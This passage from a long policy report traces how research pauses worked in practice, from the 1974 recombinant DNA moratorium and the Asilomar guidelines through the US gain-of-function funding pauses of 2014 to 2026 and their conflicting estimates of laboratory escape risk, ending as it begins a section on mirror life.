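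Regulators probably helped most by making every airline adopt a device that already worked. The engineer Don Bateman developed an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The FAA required it on large airliners from the mid-1970s, after an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, and such crashes became much rarer. Both the inventor and the regulator deserve credit, but accident statistics can't show how much each contributed. Voluntary work also helped. In 1998, a joint group of airlines, manufacturers and officials set out to cut the American fatality risk by 80% in ten years, mostly without new rules. The risk fell by 83%, though some of that would have happened anyway.

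Airlines and manufacturers also had their own reasons to improve. A crash kills the airline's staff and customers, is widely reported, and leaves a flight recorder that usually shows what went wrong. Regulators could therefore write rules after each accident and count on the industry to survive and follow them.

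## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 moratorium and the rules that replaced it

In 1974 molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments before anyone had been hurt or knew whether the experiments were dangerous, whereas aviation regulators wrote most of their rules after people had died. Most of the suspended work resumed within a year under strict safety requirements, which the US government relaxed as the feared harms failed to appear.

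### The tumour-virus experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Around 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, began using it to study SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA found in bacteria, and put the result into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria would copy, or clone, the viral genes when they divided.

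Mertz described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so escaped bacteria might carry a tumour virus's genes into people. Nobody knew whether SV40 could cause cancer in humans. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports that several million people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and that the available records showed no change in their cancer rates.

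Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the last step that autumn. His laboratory joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube but never put them into bacteria. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to make such molecules. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that when someone at a meeting asked whether she had tried to clone them, she said she had sterilised them instead.

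Berg's group lost the lead because of this restraint. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned recombinant plasmids made from bacterial DNA. Later that year they cloned frog genes with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, who had picked frog DNA partly because it was unlikely to raise safety concerns. Cohen and Boyer got the patents on the technique. The known risk stopped one experiment and led researchers to apply the technique to safer material.

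In January 1973 Berg held a meeting on tumour viruses at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The experts found no evidence that any of the known viruses caused cancer in humans, but they disagreed about how much risk was tolerable. Francis Black of Yale said that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. Berg replied that ignoring the hazards meant playing "Russian roulette" with people who depended on scientists' judgment. He then had his staff tested and found that all of them had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had been reaching them, though none had fallen ill.

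### The 1974 letter

Boyer described his results at a conference in June 1973, and alarmed participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 his committee, which included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

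- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself

The letter did not restrict most other work. It asked scientists who wanted to put other animal DNA into bacteria, as Morrow had, only to weigh the decision carefully. Berg's committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The committee asked NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

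The 1974 moratorium was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop recombinant DNA molecules from spreading.

Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so that claim depends on the absence of known breaches. It is still plausible because scientists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the breach. The pause was also short and narrow, and it bound the leaders of the field, who had proposed it. Berg's competitors stopped too, unlike in 1971, when he had lost ground by stopping alone.

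Some Europeans were suspicious all the same. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, reported one colleague's view that the Americans had obtained the first interesting results and were now keeping everyone else out. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes wider fears that the pause would leave Europe further behind.

### The Asilomar conference

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Berg chose the final list. Most of the scientists were molecular biologists, and many were waiting to run experiments.

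One panel proposed detailed restrictions on work with plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of its members had experience with organisms that cause them, and they admitted they had too little. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. Watson now wanted the moratorium to end without the panel's restrictions, and the biochemist Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. By contrast, Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, refused to sign his panel's report and argued that work with animal viruses should wait for safer bacteria.

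Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory, an idea that helped both sides. On the third evening, lawyers spoke about who would be liable for an accident and which government agencies might step in. Fredrickson writes that the talks made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight. The next morning a large majority voted to resume work with safeguards, and four or five people opposed the statement as a whole. Cohen, one of them, protested that he could not support something whose wording he had not seen.

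Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) adopted the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* divides experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and describes precautions for each. They expected the first risk estimates to be "difficult and intuitive", so they wanted precautions to start strict and change with the evidence. They also advised against some experiments altogether for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes.

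A risk threshold would have required probabilities that nobody had. To match containment to risk, scientists only had to rank experiments from safer to more dangerous. But even when the ranking is correct, the containment requirements can still be too strict or too lax at every level, and the ranking alone can't show which.

Neither condition for ending the 1974 pause had really been met. The hazards were still unknown, and the weakened bacteria did not yet exist. The conference ended the pause because its participants expected to have the bacteria soon. It required them for most work with animal viruses, so those experiments in effect remained paused.

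### The NIH guidelines

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the conference's provisional statement the day after it ended, as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Full guidelines followed in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
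| P2 | Safety cabinets for work that could release bacteria into the air |
| P3 | Lower air pressure in the laboratory, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through built-in gloves |

Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used ordinary E. coli K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses. EK2 used versions that scientists had weakened and tested in the laboratory, and EK3 used versions whose weakness tests in animals or people had confirmed.

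At EK2, no more than about 1 in 100 million bacteria could keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory. If a worker accidentally swallows a thousand of them, the expected number of survivors is

1,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1/100,000

A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so spilling a litre would leave about 10,000 survivors. Biological containment therefore protected well against small accidents but poorly against large ones. This is one reason the guidelines also limited experiments known to make harmful products to 10 litres. Physical and biological barriers also tend to fail for different reasons, unlike two identical pumps in a nuclear plant. For example, a worker's carelessness may cause a spill, but it does not make the bacteria more likely to survive outside the lab.

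The guidelines did not forbid a scientist in 1977 from cloning the human insulin gene, but they required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. They were this strict because the scientists at Asilomar had judged DNA from humans and other primates the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, according to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). The scientist would therefore have needed a P4 laboratory, and very few existed.

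Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in 1976, instead arranged for chemists in southern California to build an insulin gene from scratch. A synthetic gene contains only the sequence its makers chose, so it could not bring an unknown virus with it, and the strictest rules did not apply. The guidelines thus gave Genentech a reason to choose a method without that hazard. Arthur Riggs, one of the scientists involved, later said that the controversy had changed their plan. The team produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978.

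Compliance was weaker elsewhere. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF cloned rat insulin DNA in a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi writes that the researcher's colleagues noticed the error on 4 February and kept working with the clones for about a month before destroying them. NIH later certified the plasmid, so the breach probably endangered nobody. But an observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that among the young scientists there it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

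### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings and asked why such work belonged in one of the country's most crowded cities. NIH issued its guidelines on the day of a heated, televised meeting at which the city council debated a total ban, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

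The council called for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents to study the question. The board included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, it recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The city made the recommendations law in February and banned P4 work.

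The law frustrated scientists. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the city prohibited work that NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. One of them, Walter Gilbert, took his insulin experiments to Porton Down, a British laboratory for biological warfare research.

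But the law turned out to help companies. When the biotechnology firm Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, an executive preferred Cambridge because the battle there "has been fought", whereas nearby towns were unpredictable. The Genetics Institute, another new firm, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents came to a meeting, the city refused a permit, and the firm settled in Cambridge instead. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had their own rules, and the region had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the rules helped the industry grow because investors could plan around them. Harvard and MIT were a bigger attraction, but his evidence from Biogen's internal documents shows that a firm may prefer a strict rule to an unpredictable one.

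### The evidence and the relaxation of the rules

In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about *E. coli* K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Biologists were also learning that animal genes contain stretches that a cell must cut out before it can make the right protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a natural animal gene would rarely work in them.

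NIH tested the original worry about viruses more directly. Its scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some injected preparations caused infections, though far less readily than the virus itself. NIH had to do the work in a P4 laboratory, so the precautions slowed research that could show whether they were necessary.

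In December 1978 NIH moved most experiments to lower levels of containment and exempted the safest ones. It also enlarged its advisory committee, which had been made up almost entirely of scientists, to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Anyone could now propose a change to the guidelines, and NIH revised them about every three months until August 1982. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of clones in ten years without any demonstrated hazard.

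That record is strong evidence about ordinary experiments, especially since many took place under the looser rules. It is much weaker evidence about the experiments NIH had prohibited, because few or no scientists had done them.

Some of the reassuring evidence was already available in 1975. Fredrickson points out that the plasmid panel had considered in its report how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb it. At a slower conference, participants might have written milder rules. After the experts at Falmouth agreed, NIH took another 18 months to relax the guidelines, partly because it published two sets of proposals and held public hearings on them.

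### How much time was lost

The moratorium lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment. Experiments that needed weakened bacteria were delayed longer, because NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems by January 1977, two and a half years after the letter. Scientists who needed a P4 laboratory had to wait for one, travel to one or, like Boyer, find another method. European governments paid for a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg, but rule changes made it obsolete soon after it was built.

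The restrictions set industry back less. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Genentech opened 14 months after Asilomar, and human insulin made by bacteria reached the market in 1982, nine years after the frog-gene experiment, which is fast for a new kind of drug. The insulin might have arrived a year or so sooner without the guidelines, but nobody can say, because the synthetic method they encouraged also worked well.

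The rules more clearly affected who came first. Berg and Mertz gave up the first cloning experiment, and Cohen and Boyer did it instead. Gilbert's group and a rival group at UCSF tried to clone the natural human insulin gene, which required P4 containment, while Genentech avoided that requirement.

### Criticisms and replies

Before the Asilomar vote, the activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate their own field and that the public should take part. The scientists did have an interest in resuming work. Yet the rules they wrote were stricter than later evidence justified, and the Cambridge residents, who had no such interest, accepted them with few additions. This suggests that self-interest did not badly distort the result, although the residents began from the scientists' own scheme. Anderson's complaint that the people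 judging the danger were experts on DNA who knew too little about disease may have been the better one.

The organisers also limited the agenda. Baltimore announced at the start that the conference would not discuss weapons or the genetic engineering of humans. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the conference focused "on the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who took part, made a similar criticism that year, according to Inf'OGM (2025).

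In the organisers' defence, they had three and a half days and barely reached agreement on laboratory safety. As Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, governments had also already agreed to a treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month later. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme in the same years and tried to use genetic engineering in it. Containment protects against accidents but not against someone who wants to release a pathogen, and deliberate release became a central issue in later disputes over research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

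The most practical objection was that the guidelines bound only institutions with federal funding. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a floor vote in either chamber. Companies could still submit their plans to NIH voluntarily, and according to Talbot, 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983. They had good reason to, since an accident could have brought lawsuits and a ban. But that figure does not show how many companies stayed away, or whether those that registered followed the rules.

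One benefit of having no law was that NIH could relax its guidelines every few months, which would have been much harder with a statute. Fredrickson worried that Congress would pass inflexible rules out of fear, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Congress might have avoided this inflexibility by requiring companies to follow the guidelines and leaving their content to NIH.

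### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents spent four days at Asilomar discussing the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The organisers invited a much wider group than Berg had, including early-career researchers and Indigenous organisations, and they included weapons, which Baltimore had excluded. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) lists five themes: pathogens and bioweapons, AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), the use of engineered organisms outside conventional containment, and how to think about biotechnology's future.

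The participants published 27 separate "entreaties", or appeals, on these subjects but did not agree on one set of rules. During the meeting, civil society groups questioned its authority. In an open statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), they said scientists must not regulate themselves.

The wider agenda in 2025 made agreement harder. In 1975 the scientists had one technique to consider and a pause to end, and NIH was ready to apply their answer to the laboratories it funded. In 2025 an entreaty needed the names of at least 30 participants, about a tenth of those present, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, so two contradictory entreaties could both qualify.

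## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous: funding pauses and reviews since 2011

Some virologists alter viruses to learn what would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. This is known as gain-of-function research, though strictly the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such changes are harmless. Since 2011, scientists or officials have suspended parts of the field three times, each time for longer than planned. The first suspension was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year, and the second was meant to last 12 months but lasted more than three years. The third began in 2025 and could have ended after about four months, but it was still in force more than a year later.

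### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two groups revealed that they had made forms of it able to spread among ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH had paid for both projects. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic at all, which some virologists doubted.

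The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the details out of the papers. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it voted in favor of publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and the journals published both. The viruses already existed when the board first saw the papers, so it could advise only on who should have access to the details.

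In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop this kind of work on H5N1 for 60 days. The pause lasted more than a year, according to KPBS's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017). As in 1974, the leaders of the field proposed the pause themselves. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review their rules, but they did not make the pause's end depend on any finding about the danger. In January 2013 they declared the moratorium over, except in countries that had not yet settled their rules, such as the United States. The US government published new policies a month later, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

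### The funding pause of October 2014

In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu in separate incidents. Neither incident involved gain-of-function work, but both showed that even respected laboratories made serious mistakes. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals.

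The pause covered studies of natural viruses only if the tests were likely to strengthen them. Funding agencies decided which projects it covered. According to the U.S. Government's answers to common questions, work under government contracts had to stop, but scientists with existing grants were only asked to stop. An agency head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

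NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected by the funding pause. Its director, Francis Collins, later put the number at 21 and said that ten of them had received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Root (2014) reported in *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* that some MERS and flu studies had resumed by late December 2014. Because nearly half of the projects were exempted, the definition seems to have covered much work that officials did not want to stop.

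The pause was to end only when the government adopted a new policy, however reassuring the evidence about the risk. Officials hoped to finish the policy in under a year but took 38 months.

Much of that time went on a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages, which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific prepared for the NSABB. Its analysts found the data on laboratory accidents too poor to estimate absolute probabilities for many of the questions, so they mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. Such a comparison, like the ranking of experiments at Asilomar, can't show whether any experiment is safe enough. In 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight.

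### Estimates of escape that differ by a factor of millions

Other researchers did publish absolute figures. They estimated different things, which explains some of the spread:

| Estimate | What might happen | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester, 2012 | A virus escapes from one laboratory | About 1 in 330 |
| Klotz and Sylvester, 2012 | A virus escapes from any of 42 laboratories | About 1 in 8 |
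| Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014 | One laboratory starts a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Fouchier, 2015 | His laboratory starts a pandemic | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester, who write about biological weapons, counted escapes, and most escapes would not cause a pandemic. The last two estimates are harder to reconcile. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, started from American records of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous organisms at high containment, or about 0.2% a year. Published models suggested that one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic with a transmissible flu virus:

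0.002 × 0.05 = 1 in 10,000

0.002 × 0.6 = roughly 1 in 1,000

They estimated that such a pandemic could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. Multiplied by the chance of a laboratory causing one, that gave an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory for each year of work.

Fouchier objected that these averages did not describe his laboratory, which had specialised equipment, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and plans for quarantine. His objection was reasonable, because none of the four infections involved a virus. He reduced the estimate for each precaution and concluded that a pandemic would occur less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that he had no data to justify reductions that large.

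The choice of risk estimate almost settles whether the research is worthwhile, even before its benefits are considered. Fouchier's figure implies about one expected death every 20 years, even for a virus that would kill 1.6 billion people, so a laboratory whose research saved 100 lives a year would be plainly worthwhile. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure implies that the same laboratory would cause 20 expected deaths for each life it saved. Supporters and critics could each cite a published calculation, and too few accidents had been recorded to prove either wrong.

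Fouchier's figure is the less believable of the two, because his precautions, like the pumps in a nuclear plant, can fail together. Antiviral drugs and quarantine, for example, both depend on the worker noticing the exposure. Suppose that when the worker does notice, each independently stops 9 in 10 infections from spreading, so that together they let through 1 in 100. If 1 exposure in 5 goes unnoticed, the share that gets through is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 1 in 5. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thinks the virus is most likely to escape through someone who doesn't know they are infected.

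Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about flawed arguments also applies. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his estimate.

Past accidents also make very low estimates hard to accept for laboratories in general. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. In Beijing it spread to other people, one of whom died. The flu that spread worldwide in 1977 so closely resembled strains from the 1950s that many researchers blame a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. But these cases don't confirm the high estimates, since they involved different viruses and often weaker precautions.

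### What the research is for

Supporters of the research argue that dangerous viruses will evolve whether or not anyone studies them. If scientists know which genetic changes help a bird flu spread among mammals, health officials can look for those changes in samples from farms and markets, and choose which strains to prepare vaccines against. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the NSABB, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist" and feared that the pause had delayed vital work. Some of the research has a more immediate use, because vaccine makers need viruses that grow well and researchers testing drugs need laboratory animals that can catch the disease.

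Lipsitch replied that experiments to create transmissible viruses had "done almost nothing" for pandemic preparedness. A change that makes one strain spread may have no effect in another, so laboratory results are an uncertain guide to the next natural virus. Warnings also help only if countries collect samples widely and analyse them quickly. Supporters can answer that an uncertain warning is better than none, and that surveillance will improve. This is a fair defence of studies that use weakened viruses or parts of viruses, but a weaker justification for making a new strain that could cause a pandemic.

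A rough calculation shows how much benefit the riskiest work would need to have. Flu pandemics have struck about four times since 1918. If future ones come as often and kill a million people each, they will kill about 40,000 people a year on average. A laboratory that causes 2,000 expected deaths a year would have to cut that toll by 5% to prevent as many deaths as it causes. If a pandemic as bad as the one in 1918, which killed perhaps 50 million people, can still be expected once a century, a reduction of about 0.4% would be enough. Even that is a lot to ask of one laboratory, and the figure of 2,000 deaths is the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates.

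Publication is a separate problem, because containment does not stop someone from copying a published result. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who served on the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, believed that scientists could do the experiments safely. He wanted to know, for example, whether Ebola could become a respiratory virus, but he did not want the public to have "a blueprint". A government that funds such research to get warning of new threats therefore also has to decide who may see the findings.

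### The review process of 2017

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals. The framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are pathogens that scientists have made more transmissible or more harmful and that are likely to spread widely and cause serious disease. The funding agency had to refer such proposals to an HHS panel, which judged them by eight criteria. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that these included scientific merit, a laboratory able to do the work safely, benefits that justified the risks, and the lack of an equally effective but safer method.

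Lipsitch called the framework a small step forward but saw a weakness in the last of these. If a scientist asks whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread among ferrets, only a dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal passes even though the answer may not be very useful. Inglesby would have preferred to see the framework working before the pause ended. Collins did not consider it a particularly significant change.

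The panel reviewed few projects. It received two in 2018 and approved both with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks, according to *Research Reviews* by ASPR, the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness. At one stage HHS counted three reviews in all. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, complains that the panel examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unmodified. HHS's record is consistent with the small number of reviews, but it shows that the first two projects were approved with changes.

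Such a low count could mean that scientists had stopped proposing dangerous work, or that agencies were failing to refer it. The agencies themselves decided which projects were "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pathogen. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that HHS define that phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS still did not consistently reveal how many projects involved enhanced pathogens, so outsiders can't tell which explanation for the low count is correct.

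### A policy that never got a trial

COVID-19 made the dispute much more bitter. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where researchers had used some American funding to alter bat coronaviruses.

In May 2024 the White House issued rules that would have sent more studies to special review, though fewer than a 2023 draft would have (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and said it was clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the studies under review. The policy covered only federally funded research, and funding agencies would still have decided which experiments needed the toughest scrutiny.

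The rules were due to take effect in May 2025. The Trump administration put them under review in January 2025 and then ordered a replacement, so nobody learned how many projects they would have covered or whether they would have worked.

### The 2025 suspension and the 2026 ban

President Trump's order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), covered any infectious agent or toxin, not just three viruses. It defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work that could have significant consequences for society and involved at least one of seven outcomes, such as greater harm, easier spread or resistance to treatment. It suspended federal funding for such research at least until a new policy, due in 120 days, was ready.

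In July NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis and reported that NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Many of the suspended studies were about resistance to drugs that the bacterium already resists in patients.

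NIH staff had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis projects safe, but the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them. NIH explained, in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that the staff should have listed every project that might meet the definition and should not have shortened the list. Pausing projects before reviewing them is defensible for a few weeks, but it becomes harmful when the review takes more than a year. ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests.

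The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Research that only might do so can be funded after a single independent body reviews it and confirms that it falls outside the ban. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals are covered, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years.

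The new review body only makes recommendations, so the agencies that want to fund the work still decide, as they did under the 2017 framework. But they no longer have sole control over which projects get further review, because the body can audit scientists' declarations. The policy puts the burden of proof on the scientist but sets no numerical risk threshold. A project counts as having potential for harm if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Reviewers must also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, even though the ban is absolute. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

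Vague rules also discourage experiments that the government would have allowed, because a scientist who might lose five years of funding over a wrong declaration has good reason to avoid work that the rules might cover. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM says the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. Such investment would reduce accidents but wouldn't address deliberate misuse.

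NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the suspension will end once agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. These conditions are again administrative and don't require any finding about risk. The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the review body and 17 November for the guidance, although another passage gives agencies until January 2027. In September about 40 projects were still suspended, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

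NIH has also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of Asilomar. The new policy described in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biological hazards and remove paperwork for low-risk work.

### Whether the work moved abroad or changed its name

There is little evidence that the 2014 pause shifted the research to laboratories overseas, as some scientists feared it would. Fouchier, the best-known researcher affected, already worked abroad, and the pause held up his NIH-funded experiments for several years because he depended on American money. The United States could restrain foreign laboratories as long as it was paying them. The 2026 policy cuts off funding for work in countries of concern. This ends American involvement in any risky research there, but it also removes that influence, and laboratories with other funding can carry on.

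The 2025 order called for a strategy within 180 days on privately funded domestic research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The 2026 policy instead leaves the subject to a working group and acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation. Institutions with federal life-science funding must still report their privately funded work of this kind each year.

There is better evidence of disputes over which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH staff debated whether it applied to coronavirus experiments planned at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and, despite concerns, let the work proceed, according to emails that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained and described in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. NIH required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original.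 In 2021 NIH told Congress that the American organisation managing the grant had not reported such a result promptly, which the organisation disputed. The pause's definition depended on what scientists could "reasonably" anticipate, so an experiment could fall outside it if the people proposing the work sincerely expected nothing dangerous to happen.

Some researchers turned to safer methods. Kawaoka's group spent part of the pause studying bird flu in a system without live virus, though Kawaoka planned to return to live virus when the pause ended. James Paulson of the Scripps Research Institute planned to use weakened flu viruses instead of a deadly strain. Genentech had likewise avoided the strictest recombinant DNA rules by choosing a safer way to make insulin.

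## Mirror life: a call to stop before the organism exists

The two flu laboratories had already made their viruses when the dispute over them began. In December 2024, by contrast, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped for years to create mirror life, called for a halt to work on it while nobody yet knew how to make it.

### What a mirror organism would be

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Living things mostly use only one form of each molecule. They make proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed units. A few small molecules, such as the amino acid glycine, are symmetrical and have no handedness.

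A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms of life's molecules. Researchers mostly discuss mirror bacteria, which would be among the simplest to build. A mirror bacterium would grow as well as its natural counterpart if it were alone in a flask with suitable nutrients. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. The danger therefore arises only if a laboratory builds mirror life, whereas virologists who strengthen bird flu can argue that nature may do the same anyway.

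### Why natural defences might fail

Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit molecules of a particular shape, and a mirror molecule may fit as badly as a left glove on a right hand. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments showing that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments immune cells need to recognise an invader, and do not reliably trigger antibodies.

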